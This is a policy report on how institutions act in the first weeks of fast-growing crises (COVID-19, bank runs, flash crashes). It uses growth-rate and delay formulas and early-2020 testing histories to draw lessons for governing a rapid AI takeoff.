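# How Institutions Act in the First Weeks of Fast-Growing Crises, and What This Implies for a Rapid AI Takeoff

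## Fast-growing crises and the idea of a rapid AI takeoff

A fast-growing crisis is an emergency that multiplies in less time than the responsible institutions normally need to reach a decision. Examples include epidemics, bank runs and flash crashes in financial markets. Some AI researchers think AI development could produce another kind, a rapid AI takeoff, in which AI capability rises so fast that years of progress at the earlier pace take months or less. No takeoff has happened yet, but investigators have recorded in detail who acted in many past epidemics, runs and crashes, when they acted, and with what result.

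### What feeds the growth

An epidemic begins with a few infected people in a population where almost nobody is immune. *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number* (Ma, 2020) sets out the simplest standard model, in which infectious people pass the disease on at a rate β and recover at a rate γ. Early on, the infected share of the population, I, grows by (β − γ)I per unit of time. If β is larger than γ, the number of infected people doubles at a regular interval, called the doubling time. Growth slows only late in the outbreak, when fewer people are left to infect. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) estimates that confirmed COVID-19 cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments intervened. At that pace, thirty cases become about thirty thousand in a month.

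A bank lends money out for years but promises depositors that they can withdraw theirs at any time. This works as long as they don't all withdraw at once. If depositors come to believe that many others are about to withdraw, each has a reason to withdraw first, whether or not the original rumour was true. The bank then calls in loans early and sells assets at fire-sale prices to repay them, and the losses can bankrupt a bank that was sound the week before. *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2022) credits this account to the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, who modelled it in 1983. Depositors can now withdraw their money from a phone. *Depositor Behaviour and Interest Rate and Liquidity Risks in the Financial System* (Financial Stability Board, 2024) reports that customers withdrew around 20–30% of deposits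 per day in the three fastest runs of March 2023, compared with an average of 1% per day in earlier runs.

A flash crash is a collapse in market prices within minutes, often with a rebound soon after. Computer programs do much of the trading in modern markets, without a person approving each order. Many of these programs sell when a price drops past a set level, to limit losses. Other programs normally offer to buy and sell all day, but tend to pull back when prices move abnormally. So one large sale can push a price down far enough to trigger automatic selling just as the usual buyers leave. That selling can lower the price further and trigger other programs to sell.

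What drives a crisis determines what can stop it. A government can end a bank run by guaranteeing deposits, because the run is driven by depositors' beliefs about what other people will do. In theory, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out, the government never has to pay out on a guarantee that depositors trust. An exchange can stop trading programs from reacting to one another by halting trading. A health ministry can't slow a virus with a promise, and its equivalent of halting trading is to keep people away from one another, at enormous cost.

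### Takeoff, explosion, jump

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares two ways that writers on AI have defined the speed of a "takeoff". The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the time between human-level AI and AI far beyond it, and called a takeoff fast if this took minutes to days and moderate if it took months to years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth, and called a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. These measures can give different results if capability surges inside laboratories while the economy carries on as before. The definition of rapid AI takeoff above compares progress with its earlier pace, which avoids having to agree on what counts as human-level. It also suits the study of institutions, because their habits formed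 around that earlier pace.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid takeoff caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, break the mechanism into two steps. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it again. This feedback loop broadly resembles contagion, with research labour in place of infected people.

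The loop does not have to lead to an explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term recursive self-improvement for the whole process, including cases where it only speeds up progress by some multiple or where the gains quickly fade. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that many researchers reject the idea of an explosion altogether, and the evidence on whether one is possible needs separate treatment. Chan, Winter and colleagues concede that a precise, measurable definition of "intelligence explosion" remains future work. An official who wanted to act at the onset of an explosion would therefore first have to decide what to measure, whereas epidemiologists can at least count cases.

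A capability jump is a smaller, more concrete event, in which a single new model or result can do much more in some field than its predecessors. Some apparent jumps come from how researchers measure ability. Sarma and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which sudden leaps in ability turned into smooth improvement once researchers scored the probabilities a model gave to its answers, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. But institutions can still face sudden changes when a model improves smoothly. A model that gradually gets better at breaking into computer networks still succeeds for the first time on a particular day. And if a company improves a system privately for months before releasing it, everyone else experiences a jump, even if progress inside the company was gradual.

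Automated AI R&D is AI research and engineering that AI systems do with little human work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) describes degrees of automation, ranging from using AI to suggest hypotheses to deploying teams of artificial researchers that do everything from choosing ideas to analysing results. Companies have already automated some of this work. Anthropic, for instance, reports that the share of R&D work its systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

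Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI system for its own work, often before any release. It differs from development because the system is already doing useful work. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them. These systems may also run with fewer restrictions there, since companies often use "helpful-only" versions, built to comply with any request, according to Kwon and Casper (2026) in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. When a company releases a product, regulators learn about it from users' complaints, outside researchers' tests and journalists' reports. Internal use produces none of these signals. AI companies also have a competitive reason to keep their internal systems secret, whereas a hospital that sees a strange pneumonia has no such reason to hide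 the case from other hospitals.

Governments that cope with ordinary technical change may struggle with a rapid AI takeoff because they would have much less time to make decisions. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this by imagining the twentieth century sped up tenfold. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. A takeoff would create similar pressure because research would accelerate while people still needed sleep and legislatures kept to their calendars. Chan, Padarath and colleagues add that haste produces bad rules, such as restrictions that are too broad to be useful or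 impossible to enforce. They allow, however, that a visible acceleration might finally get policymakers' attention.

### The chain every response passes through

Whatever the crisis, a response has to pass through the same sequence of links.

1. Measure. Somebody has to collect data that would look different if the crisis had begun: test results, deposit balances, prices, the performance of AI models on hard tasks.
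2. Recognize. Somebody has to conclude that the data show the crisis and not noise. This is harder than it looks afterwards. Ma finds no reliable rule for how much of an epidemic curve to use when estimating its growth rate, because a short series is erratic and a long one already contains the slowdown.
3. Decide. An official, a board or a minister chooses what to do. A trigger, which is a measurement or event, fixed in advance, that starts a stated response, moves this argument to a calmer time. AI developers have a version of their own, the if-then commitment: a promise to take set safety measures if a model reaches a set capability.
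4. Have the legal power. A pre-authorized power is one that lawmakers granted before the crisis and that an official can use without new legislation. Resolution, the legal procedure by which authorities take over a failing bank and wind it down or sell it, depends on powers of this sort.
5. Carry out. This takes staff, supplies and working systems, and somebody on the other end who complies. For AI, one possible response is pacing, which means deliberately slowing development or pausing it for a time.
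6. Review and end. Somebody has to check whether the response works, and then tighten it, relax it or withdraw it.

A circuit breaker, the rule that halts trading automatically when prices move by a set amount, combines the early links in the chain of response into a single mechanism. In most responses, people in different places are responsible for different links, and a delay in one delays all the later ones. If a laboratory takes ten days to report, the minister starts ten days late, by which time the problem has grown.

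*Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* illustrates the size of the effect with a simulation in which restrictions adjust continuously to measured cases, starting from 100 infected people. In one run, the case numbers come from hospital tests and arrive 14 days late, while in the other they come from rapid public tests and arrive after two days. The shorter delay cut total cases by 80%, with slightly milder restrictions on average. Part of the gain arises because fresher data allow the policy to react more strongly to changes in cases. When the data are two weeks old, a strong reaction may no longer suit the current state of the outbreak. These results come from a model, and real governments do not adjust restrictions so smoothly. But the limit that delay imposes comes from control theory, and tuning the policy cannot remove it.

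There is also a delay between acting and seeing the effect. Pellis and colleagues found that distancing measures typically did not affect case counts until at least nine days after they began, long enough for cases to grow eightfold. Cases could therefore double several times while governments waited to see whether a mild measure was working before trying a stronger one.

Public health officials have timed each stage from detection to response in real outbreaks. Under the 7-1-7 target, a health system should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day, and complete seven early response actions within a further seven days. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials met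 the detection target in 54% of events, the notification target in 71%, the response target in 49%, and all three in 27%. The countries chose events that represented their main risks and had usable data, so these percentages can't be generalized to all outbreaks. The main cause of delay differed by stage, so fixing one would not fix the others. Detection most often stalled because health workers did not suspect the disease, notification because somebody failed to report, and response because money and other resources were slow to arrive.

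Thailand has since applied the target on a much larger scale, to 1,435 events between January 2024 and June 2025. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports that the system met the detection target in 85% of events, the notification target in 73% and the response target in 83%, but met all three in only 50%, which is close to the product of the three rates.

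For the most dangerous diseases, Thai officials detected only 71% of events on time, but notified on time in 95% and responded on time in 99%. Help can still come late despite the high scores for notification and response, because the clock for each stage starts when the previous stage ends. A team can respond within its seven days to an outbreak that went unnoticed for months. In the five-country study, one event took 157 days to detect. Judging a response therefore requires the total time since the crisis began, as well as the score for each stage.

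### Why these three crises

Epidemics unfold over weeks, bank runs over days and flash crashes over minutes. The main reason to study them together is that nobody knows how fast an AI takeoff would be, and a lesson that holds at all three speeds is safer to apply to AI than one that holds only for epidemics. Comparing them should also show roughly how fast a crisis must move before people have no time to deliberate. A cabinet can meet several times in the first weeks of an outbreak but not at all during a flash crash.

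The other reason is that all three leave dated records, such as laboratory reports, minutes of meetings, withdrawal requests and exchange logs, from which we can establish who knew what and when. Without dates, it is very hard to tell whether an institution lacked information or had it and did not act.

This selection of cases is biased, though, because investigators write long reports about disasters and few about outbreaks that died out by themselves or rumours that depositors ignored. This makes early action look wiser, and false alarms look rarer, than they are. Some crises may also move too fast for any response to work. The Financial Stability Board concluded that in a few of the 2023 bank runs, deposits left so quickly that no amount of bank liquidity would have prevented the failure, and that the remedy was to deal with the banks' weaknesses beforehand.

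The window for action runs from the first usable signal to the point after which action no longer prevents the main harm. How much of it is left when somebody acts depends on how fast the crisis grows and on the delays at each step between signal and action. The question is which preparations have let institutions act within that window, and which of those could carry over to AI, where the first signal may appear inside a company that has no duty to report it. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that governments must prepare in advance because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. That is plausible, but it leaves open what to prepare, and earlier crises provide evidence on that.

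## How growth rate and delay determine the time left to act

Suppose a country has 1,000 recorded cases of a new disease, the number doubles every three days, and the hospitals can cope with 64,000. Reaching 64,000 takes six doublings, so the hospitals fill up in 18 days. Suppose also that laboratories take ten days to report, ministers then take five days to agree on restrictions, and the restrictions take another 12 days to slow the recorded cases. These delays add up to 27 days, so the restrictions take effect nine days after the hospitals fill up, even if nobody makes a mistake.

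### The window formula

A quantity with doubling time τ multiplies by 2^(t/τ) in a time t. It therefore climbs from the level at which somebody detects it to a critical level in a time of τ·log₂(critical level ÷ level at detection), where the logarithm counts the doublings in between. Subtracting the delays gives W, the part of the window for action that institutions have not used up:

W = τ·log₂(critical level ÷ level at detection) − (measurement delay + decision delay + delay before the measure takes effect)

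If W is positive, officials have that much time to spare. If it is negative, the quantity reaches 2^(−W/τ) times the critical level. In the example, W is −9 days, or three doublings, so cases reach 512,000, eight times hospital capacity. The caseload looks manageable for most of that time. When the ministers first read the figure of 1,000, the true number is already about 10,000, and when they agree on restrictions it is 32,000, still only half of capacity.

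All the terms have to describe the same quantity. If the levels count recorded cases, the days people spend infected but undiagnosed belong to the delay before a measure takes effect, and also including them in the measurement delay would count them twice. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) estimated the delay before effect from England's case curve in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*. The lockdown came into force on 24 March 2020, and the growth of confirmed cases changed between 3 and 7 April, 10 to 14 days later.

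| Change to the example | W |
|---|---|
| None | −9 days |
| Detect at 500 cases instead of 1,000 | −6 days |
| Double hospital capacity to 128,000 | −6 days |
| Report in 2 days instead of 10 | −1 day |
| Report in 2 days and decide in 1 instead of 5 | +3 days |

Detecting the outbreak at half as many cases gains one doubling time, which is three days here. Doubling hospital capacity gains the same, which is why Pellis and colleagues described it as an extreme effort for three days of reprieve. Shortening a delay, however, gains all the time removed, whatever the growth rate. To make up the nine missing days through earlier detection alone, the country would have to notice the outbreak at 125 cases, when the counts are still erratic.

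For a disease that doubled every month, halving the level at which it was detected would gain a month, and saving a few days in reporting would hardly matter. If something doubled every hour and the delays totaled one day, it would have to be detected at about one seventeen-millionth of the critical level for the response to come in time. At that speed, the only realistic course is to remove the delays by settling the response in advance.

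Officials also have to estimate the doubling time, and W is very sensitive to it. In March 2020 the UK government's scientific advisers assumed that cases doubled every five to six days, in line with prominent early estimates based mostly on Chinese data. They revised this after 20 March, when Pellis and colleagues and a team at Public Health England separately presented estimates of three days. In the example, officials who assumed six days when the true figure was three would have calculated a W of +9 and thought they had nine days to spare, when they were already nine days late. The true figure for Britain is still uncertain. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, put it at 3.7 to 4.2 days in a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). A doubling time of four days gives a W of −3.

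The formula assumes that the doubling time is constant and that the measure stops growth completely once it takes effect, but many measures only lengthen the doubling time. If growth is faster than exponential, as it might be in an AI takeoff, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the formula overestimates W.

### Acting before the threat is certain

The formula also takes for granted that the threat is real. Early on, officials may have only a few odd cases and a suspicion, and they have to choose between acting now and waiting for better data. Suppose that waiting one period, say a week, would settle the matter. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, ΔL the harm that the week's wait would add if it is, and C the cost of a false alarm. If the threat is real, waiting costs ΔL. If it is not, acting now wastes C. The cost of the measure in a real crisis drops out,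 because officials would pay it this week or next. They should therefore act now when

p·ΔL > (1 − p)·C

With p = 0.1 this becomes 0.1·ΔL > 0.9·C, so acting is right if a week's delay would do more than nine times as much damage as a false alarm. Faster growth makes this condition easier to meet. If harm doubles every three days, a week multiplies it by five, so waiting adds about four times the harm that would occur despite immediate action. Acting on a 10% chance is then right if the harm despite immediate action exceeds about 2.2 times C. If harm doubles every 30 days, a week's delay adds only 18%, and the harm despite immediate action would have to exceed about fifty times C.

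Each possible measure has its own C. A government facing a 10% chance of an epidemic may have good reason to order tests and protective equipment, which cost little if the alarm is false, but not yet to close schools.

In this rule, waiting helps only because it may spare officials from acting on a false alarm, so it helps less if a week's data would settle little. Suppose that the data would expose a false alarm only with probability q, and that officials would otherwise go ahead at the end of the week. The condition becomes p·ΔL > (1 − p)·q·C. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, ΔL has to exceed only 1.8 times C. If q is close to zero, waiting achieves almost nothing, and the choice is between acting now and not acting at all. Acting is then worthwhile if p·H exceeds the measure's cost, where H is all the harm that the measure could prevent.

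Slow measurement lowers q, because when data arrive ten days late, waiting a week reveals nothing about that week. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* (2021) notes that learning more before choosing a measure sometimes brings the greatest expected benefit. For an epidemic growing as fast as early COVID-19, however, it concludes that there is effectively no time to learn before deciding. The rule doesn't cover measures that people will tolerate only for a limited time, which may have to end sooner if they start sooner.

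Waiting for other experts to agree takes time too. Ferguson told the Inquiry that his centre published its first estimate of the infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, on 11 February 2020. The government's modelling advisers wanted comparable estimates from several independent groups, and did not report the ratio in a consensus statement until after 1 March. That delay was at least 19 days, long enough for almost five doublings at the pace he estimated for mid-March. But independent checks also helped the advisers revise their estimate of the doubling time quickly, because two separate analyses had reached the same answer.

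### What one week cost in spring 2020

The rule requires a value for ΔL. Several teams have estimated ΔL for COVID-19 by simulating the spring of 2020 with the same measures starting earlier. Most used compartmental models, in which simulated people move from susceptible to exposed, infected and recovered. Pei, Kandula and Shaman, cited by Arnold and colleagues, estimated that starting measures one week earlier in the United States would have averted 57% of reported infections and 54% of reported deaths by 3 May. They estimated that starting two weeks earlier would have averted 89% of both.

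Arnold and colleagues estimated growth rates in England directly from cases confirmed by hospitals and public health laboratories, because the results of compartmental models depend on uncertain assumptions such as how long people stay infectious. Cases grew by about 21% a day at first and by 6% a day after the government advised people to limit their contacts, then shrank by 4% a day once the lockdown took effect. They estimated that taking both steps a week earlier would have led to 74% fewer cases by 1 June, about 34,000 fewer deaths, and a lockdown of 35 days instead of 69. The 74% follows almost entirely from the early growth rate, because a week of growth at 21% a day multiplies cases by 3.8, and removing that week leaves 26% of them.

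The UK Covid-19 Inquiry relied on a more detailed model by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. It covers seven regions of England and represents care homes and hospitals separately. The team fitted it to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys of blood donors, among other data. In the model, locking down a week earlier reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% credible interval 15,900 to 38,400), while locking down a week later raised them to 132,800. Keeping the lockdown two weeks longer would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December, so each day added at the start prevented more than five times as many deaths as each day added at the end. The reduction of about half is smaller than Arnold and colleagues found, perhaps partly because infections in care homes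 kept rising during lockdown, which a single ratio of deaths to cases cannot capture.

The Inquiry's executive summary stated that modelling "has established" that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths. Humpherson (2026), the head of the UK's statistics regulator, objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that this overstated the certainty. He had also confirmed with Ferguson that the scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 deaths are therefore an estimate for delaying all these measures, and the legal order accounts for an unknown share of them. The Inquiry's secretary conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, but kept the finding that lockdown should have come a week earlier.

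The main objection to all these estimates is that people change their behaviour before anyone orders them to. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports this criticism from the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, who argue that the model combines the effects of legal restrictions and voluntary caution. Many people in Britain had cut travel and contacts before 23 March.

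The growth rates from Arnold and colleagues partly support the critics. Most of the slowdown, a fall in daily growth from 21% to 6%, appeared in the case counts before the lockdown could have affected them, and it began between 20 and 23 March. If a change in behaviour takes at least nine days to show in the counts, as Pellis and colleagues found, then people probably began keeping apart by about 14 March, before the main government advice. Some of them may have been following the instruction of 13 March to stay at home with symptoms. But at 6% a day, cases still double every 12 days, and they fell only after the lockdown.

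The objection makes it hard to say how many lives an earlier legal order would have saved by itself. It matters less for estimates of the harm done by a week of unchecked growth, because the growth did that harm regardless of what eventually ended it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* accepts that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. A harder problem is that the simulations assume people would have responded the same way a week earlier, when far fewer had died.

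Studies of other countries mostly found that acting a few days earlier or later mattered. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a 2022 review, describes a German model in which starting distancing five days earlier or later changed total cases at least threefold. In a Chinese model, starting five days late led to 351,874 cases by the end of April, and starting five days early led to 40,991. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* (2020) found a much weaker effect of timing, though it was stronger in regions that acted late. The difference was about one day in how long cases and deaths took to peak, which doesn't measure how many people fell ill.

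If ΔL is 23,000 deaths, the rule would favour action even at p = 0.1, provided a false alarm did less harm than about 2,600 deaths. If voluntary caution would have prevented half of the 23,000 deaths anyway, that limit drops to about 1,300.

### Why people expect too little growth

Officials can also get ΔL wrong because they misjudge exponential growth. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponentially growing series by intuition. According to Wagenaar and Timmers's summary in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), people's answers fitted a model of exponential growth with less than a fifth of the true exponent. Someone with that bias expects a quantity to double about once in the time it actually doubles five times. In the hospital example, they would expect capacity to last about 90 days instead of 18.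 As the 1978 paper's title indicates, longer series did not help, so officials who wait for more data may still misjudge where the curve is going.

The bias also appeared when the growth was in the news every day. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. They pictured the number growing in nearly a straight line, guessing too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average.

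In the second experiment, some participants first read a short warning about this mistake, which mentioned that cases were doubling every three days. The warning reduced the error in their estimates but did not eliminate it. The third experiment gave everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time, and asked for a forecast 15 days ahead. Half made the forecast directly, while the others first estimated the number at three-day intervals. The step-by-step group's final estimates were 173% higher. Both the warning and the intermediate steps also increased support for social distancing, but the statistical evidence for that was weaker than for the change in estimates.

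How data are presented also affects how much people underestimate exponential growth. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) tested 122 people during the pandemic and found that underestimation was worst on ordinary linear graphs, while forecasts from logarithmic graphs were close to the true values. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling takes up the same height, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people and also found that a logarithmic scale reduced the error, as did mathematical knowledge and data without noise. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found that showing a falling quantity instead of a rising one helped too. A hospital could, for instance, report beds per patient instead of the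 number of patients. Even with a falling quantity, only about a quarter of participants who saw numbers extrapolated them correctly.

Most of these experiments tested members of the public, and a minister with a team of modellers does not have to rely on intuition. But Lammers and colleagues cite earlier work that found the bias even in people with more mathematical training or experience of growth processes, and even when correct answers were rewarded. Any briefing paper can include the step-by-step method, which lists dates three days apart, doubles the number at each step, and marks the date on which it passes the critical level.

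## Detecting an outbreak early: testing and surveillance in January to March 2020

Even a correct extrapolation misleads if it starts from the wrong number of cases. In early 2020, nearly every official count of COVID-19 cases was too low and reflected infections from at least a week earlier. The size of the error depended largely on who qualified for a test and how many laboratories could run one.

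### Why confirmed cases lag infections

Someone who catches the virus feels nothing for some days, then falls ill, and may see a doctor only after getting worse. The laboratory then needs time to run the test. *Clinical Characteristics of Patients With Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* covers patients in and around Seattle who needed an ambulance in February and March 2020. Their test results came a median of five days after the ambulance did, and a quarter of the patients waited nine days or more.

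Many infected people are never counted. *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) estimates that, on average, 17–20% of infected people never develop symptoms. The report is by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the early response for the World Health Organization (WHO).

People with symptoms often did not qualify for a test. Health authorities tested and counted only patients who met a set of conditions called a case definition, which in January 2020 typically included a recent trip to Wuhan. This saved scarce tests for the patients most likely to be infected, but it made local spread very hard to find. The Panel notes in its main report, *COVID-19* (2021), that most of the cases countries outside China had reported by 30 January involved travel to China, partly because officials were testing hardly anyone else. This made it easy to mistake the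 figures for evidence that the virus was not spreading locally.

Suppose ten infected travellers arrive and pass the virus on before anyone tests them, and total infections double every three days. After three weeks there have been 1,280 infections. A testing rule that finds all ten travellers but no one else finds less than 1% of those infections.

### Reporting from Wuhan

Officials in Wuhan based their case definition on links to a market. On 29 December 2019, the doctor Zhang Jixian and her hospital reported seven patients with unexplained pneumonia, three of them from one family, according to *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (Oxford University Press, 2024), adapted from a book by Dali Yang. The next day, investigators defined a case as a pneumonia patient with exposure to the Huanan Seafood Market, or a family member of someone exposed. From 4 January, only patients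 with a link to the market could transfer to the hospital treating the outbreak. Two later studies cited by the Independent Panel linked only 55–66% of the early confirmed cases to the market, so the definition could have missed up to 45% of patients, the ones whose infections pointed to spread between people.

Some people in China knew much more than the public did. By 27 December a private laboratory, Vision Medicals, had identified a new coronavirus in a sample from a Wuhan hospital. The laboratory used commercial sequencing, which reads the genetic code of whatever is in a sample, so it can reveal a virus that has no test yet. On 30 December the city's health commission ordered hospitals to report such pneumonia cases and to keep the matter secret. Gao Fu, the head of China's national disease control centre, learned of the outbreak from social media late that evening.

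The orders leaked, and a Chinese business publication reported on one of them the next morning. WHO heard of the outbreak in three ways that day. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed to ask about the news. WHO's monitoring system picked up a translation on ProMED, a network that circulates outbreak alerts. WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin that the city's health commission had issued that afternoon, disclosing 27 cases. None of these was a notification from the Chinese government, although international rules require governments to report a potential international emergency to WHO within 24 hours of assessing it.

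The Panel's dates show how slowly the details followed. WHO asked for information on 1 January and received initial data on 44 cases on 3 January, but a more complete list came only on 16 January. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus by 2 January. A team in Shanghai submitted a complete sequence to a public database on 5 January, but other countries could not see it until 11 January. According to an Oxford University Press publication, a national health official told the Wuhan institute on 1 January not to release its data.

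The case count was unreliable too. On 9 January a Wuhan hospital entered two cases in the national reporting system. The system confirmed the submission, but the cases then disappeared. Two days later the city's health commission announced 41 confirmed cases and said investigators had found no newly infected patients after 3 January. On 15 January it said the risk of sustained spread between people was low, and the national government gave WHO the same assessment. By 18 January, officials had acknowledged in confidential instructions to provincial health authorities that the outbreak was spreading and that cases with no link to the market were growing. The public learned that the virus passed between people on 20 January, 22 days after Zhang's report.

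The Panel accepts that the evidence of spread between people was not definitive in December, and it praises the doctors who raised the alarm. But doctors had reason to keep quiet after police announced on 1 January that they had punished eight people for spreading rumours about the outbreak. National television broadcast the news the next day. Foreign health ministries that waited for proof from Wuhan were relying on officials who were withholding evidence. The Panel argues that ministries should instead assume that a new respiratory virus spreads between people unless specific evidence shows that it does not.

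### Taiwan's checks on flights from Wuhan

Taiwan's disease control agency began health checks on board flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day news of the outbreak broke. *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* (Lin, Braund and colleagues, 2020) traces this caution to SARS, a related disease that infected 346 people in Taiwan in 2003 and killed 37. Officials also expected large numbers of Taiwanese to come home from China for an election on 11 January and for the Lunar New Year.

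Much of the equipment and routine dated from 2003, including the infrared thermometers at airports, where the agency already had staff. *Tourism under the Early Phase of COVID-19 in Four APEC Economies* reports that from 5 January the agency screened people for 26 viruses if they had a fever or respiratory symptoms and had been in Wuhan in the previous 14 days. On 15 January it put the new disease in a legal category that obliges doctors to report suspected cases within 24 hours.

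On 20 January a woman arriving in Taiwan from Wuhan reported a fever and a cough at the airport. Staff sent her straight to hospital, and the next day she became Taiwan's first confirmed case. The first known patient in the United States had returned from Wuhan on 15 January and did not enter hospital until four days later.

Airport checks miss infected people who feel well, so in February Taiwanese officials also looked for cases inside the country. Taiwan's national health insurer receives claims from every doctor within 24 hours. On 12 February officials began searching its database for people who had tested negative for flu but had, for example, severe complications or pneumonia that did not respond to treatment. They found 113 people to test for coronavirus. One tested positive on 15 February and died that evening. Contact tracing then found three infected relatives, including a brother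 without symptoms. By 18 February Taiwan had confirmed 22 cases, of whom only five had been infected locally.

Early detection only partly explains these low numbers. Taiwan also barred most travellers from China and quarantined tens of thousands of people. But officials could quarantine the right people because their own border records showed who had been in Wuhan.

### South Korea and the United States by date

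South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first case on 20 January, and regulators in both countries first approved a test on 4 February.

| | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First confirmed case | 20 January | 20 January |
| First emergency approval | 4 February, for a manufacturer's test | 4 February, for the government's own test |
| Opening to other laboratories | 7 February, when 47 medical institutions began testing | 29 February, when regulators let laboratories use their own tests before review |

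South Korea had learned from an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015. At first the national disease control agency ran every test itself. It brought in local government laboratories at the end of May and private ones in June, but these had no approved tests, and officials lost time working out which research products were safe to use. Afterwards the government created an emergency use authorization, which lets laboratories use unlicensed tests temporarily during a crisis. When it first used this power, for the Zika virus in 2016, getting tests into private laboratories took about 60 days, compared with ten in 2020, according to *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025). All three work for the agency and have an interest in a favourable account, but the dates are easy to check.

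The agency decided to involve private laboratories when the country had four confirmed patients. In late January, officials invited about 20 biotech firms to a meeting and promised them fast-track approval. The first prototype was ready a week later, according to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*. The agency called for applications on 28 January and published its own testing method the next day as a reference for manufacturers. It then compared each product with that method and recommended only those that performed at least as well. Laboratories had to complete training and pass a proficiency test before they could start testing.

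South Korea's capacity rose from 2,000 to 20,000 tests a day, though it did not need all of that at once. *Evaluation of Four Commercial Kits for SARS-CoV-2 Real-Time Reverse-Transcription Polymerase Chain Reaction* reports that 369,530 people had been tested by 28 March, or roughly 7,000 a day from the time the private laboratories joined. The spare capacity mattered after 18 February, when officials linked the country's 31st case to a church in Daegu. Testing had not prevented the outbreak there, but two days later officials began testing about 9,000 church members, which let them measure the outbreak within days.

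In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed and made the test itself. It began shipping kits to state laboratories on 5 February, and within days several laboratories reported signals from samples that contained no virus. The test had three components, N1, N2 and N3, each of which detected a different stretch of one viral gene. *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) found that N1 was contaminated and that N3 had a design flaw, because two of its ingredients stuck to each other and produced a signal. When an original kit was run on pure water, N3 gave a false positive in 97% of samples and N1 in 2%. N3 got worse with age, so its error rate in February 2020 may have been lower.

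Because of the kit's instructions, this fault delayed results. If a sample tested positive for one or two of the three targets, the laboratory had to call the result inconclusive and repeat the test. If the repeat was also inconclusive, the laboratory had to contact the CDC about sending the sample to Atlanta. The kits were meant to let states test without sending samples there, NPR (2021) points out. Almost 100 laboratories reported problems, according to *Comparative analysis of COVID-19 guidelines from six countries*. On 12 February, the CDC said that a reagent was faulty and promised a replacement. *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies* (Fierce Biotech) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, did not tell laboratories until the end of the month that they could leave out the faulty component.

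American hospitals and universities could have filled the gap, since many routinely develop their own tests. The FDA seldom reviewed these tests in ordinary times. After the government declared an emergency on 31 January, however, the FDA expected laboratories to obtain an emergency authorization before using their own coronavirus tests. This procedure was meant to speed up testing, but it added a step for the laboratories most able to help. On 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories start testing while it was still reviewing their data. The FDA later described this change as unprecedented, according to *Invited commentary*.

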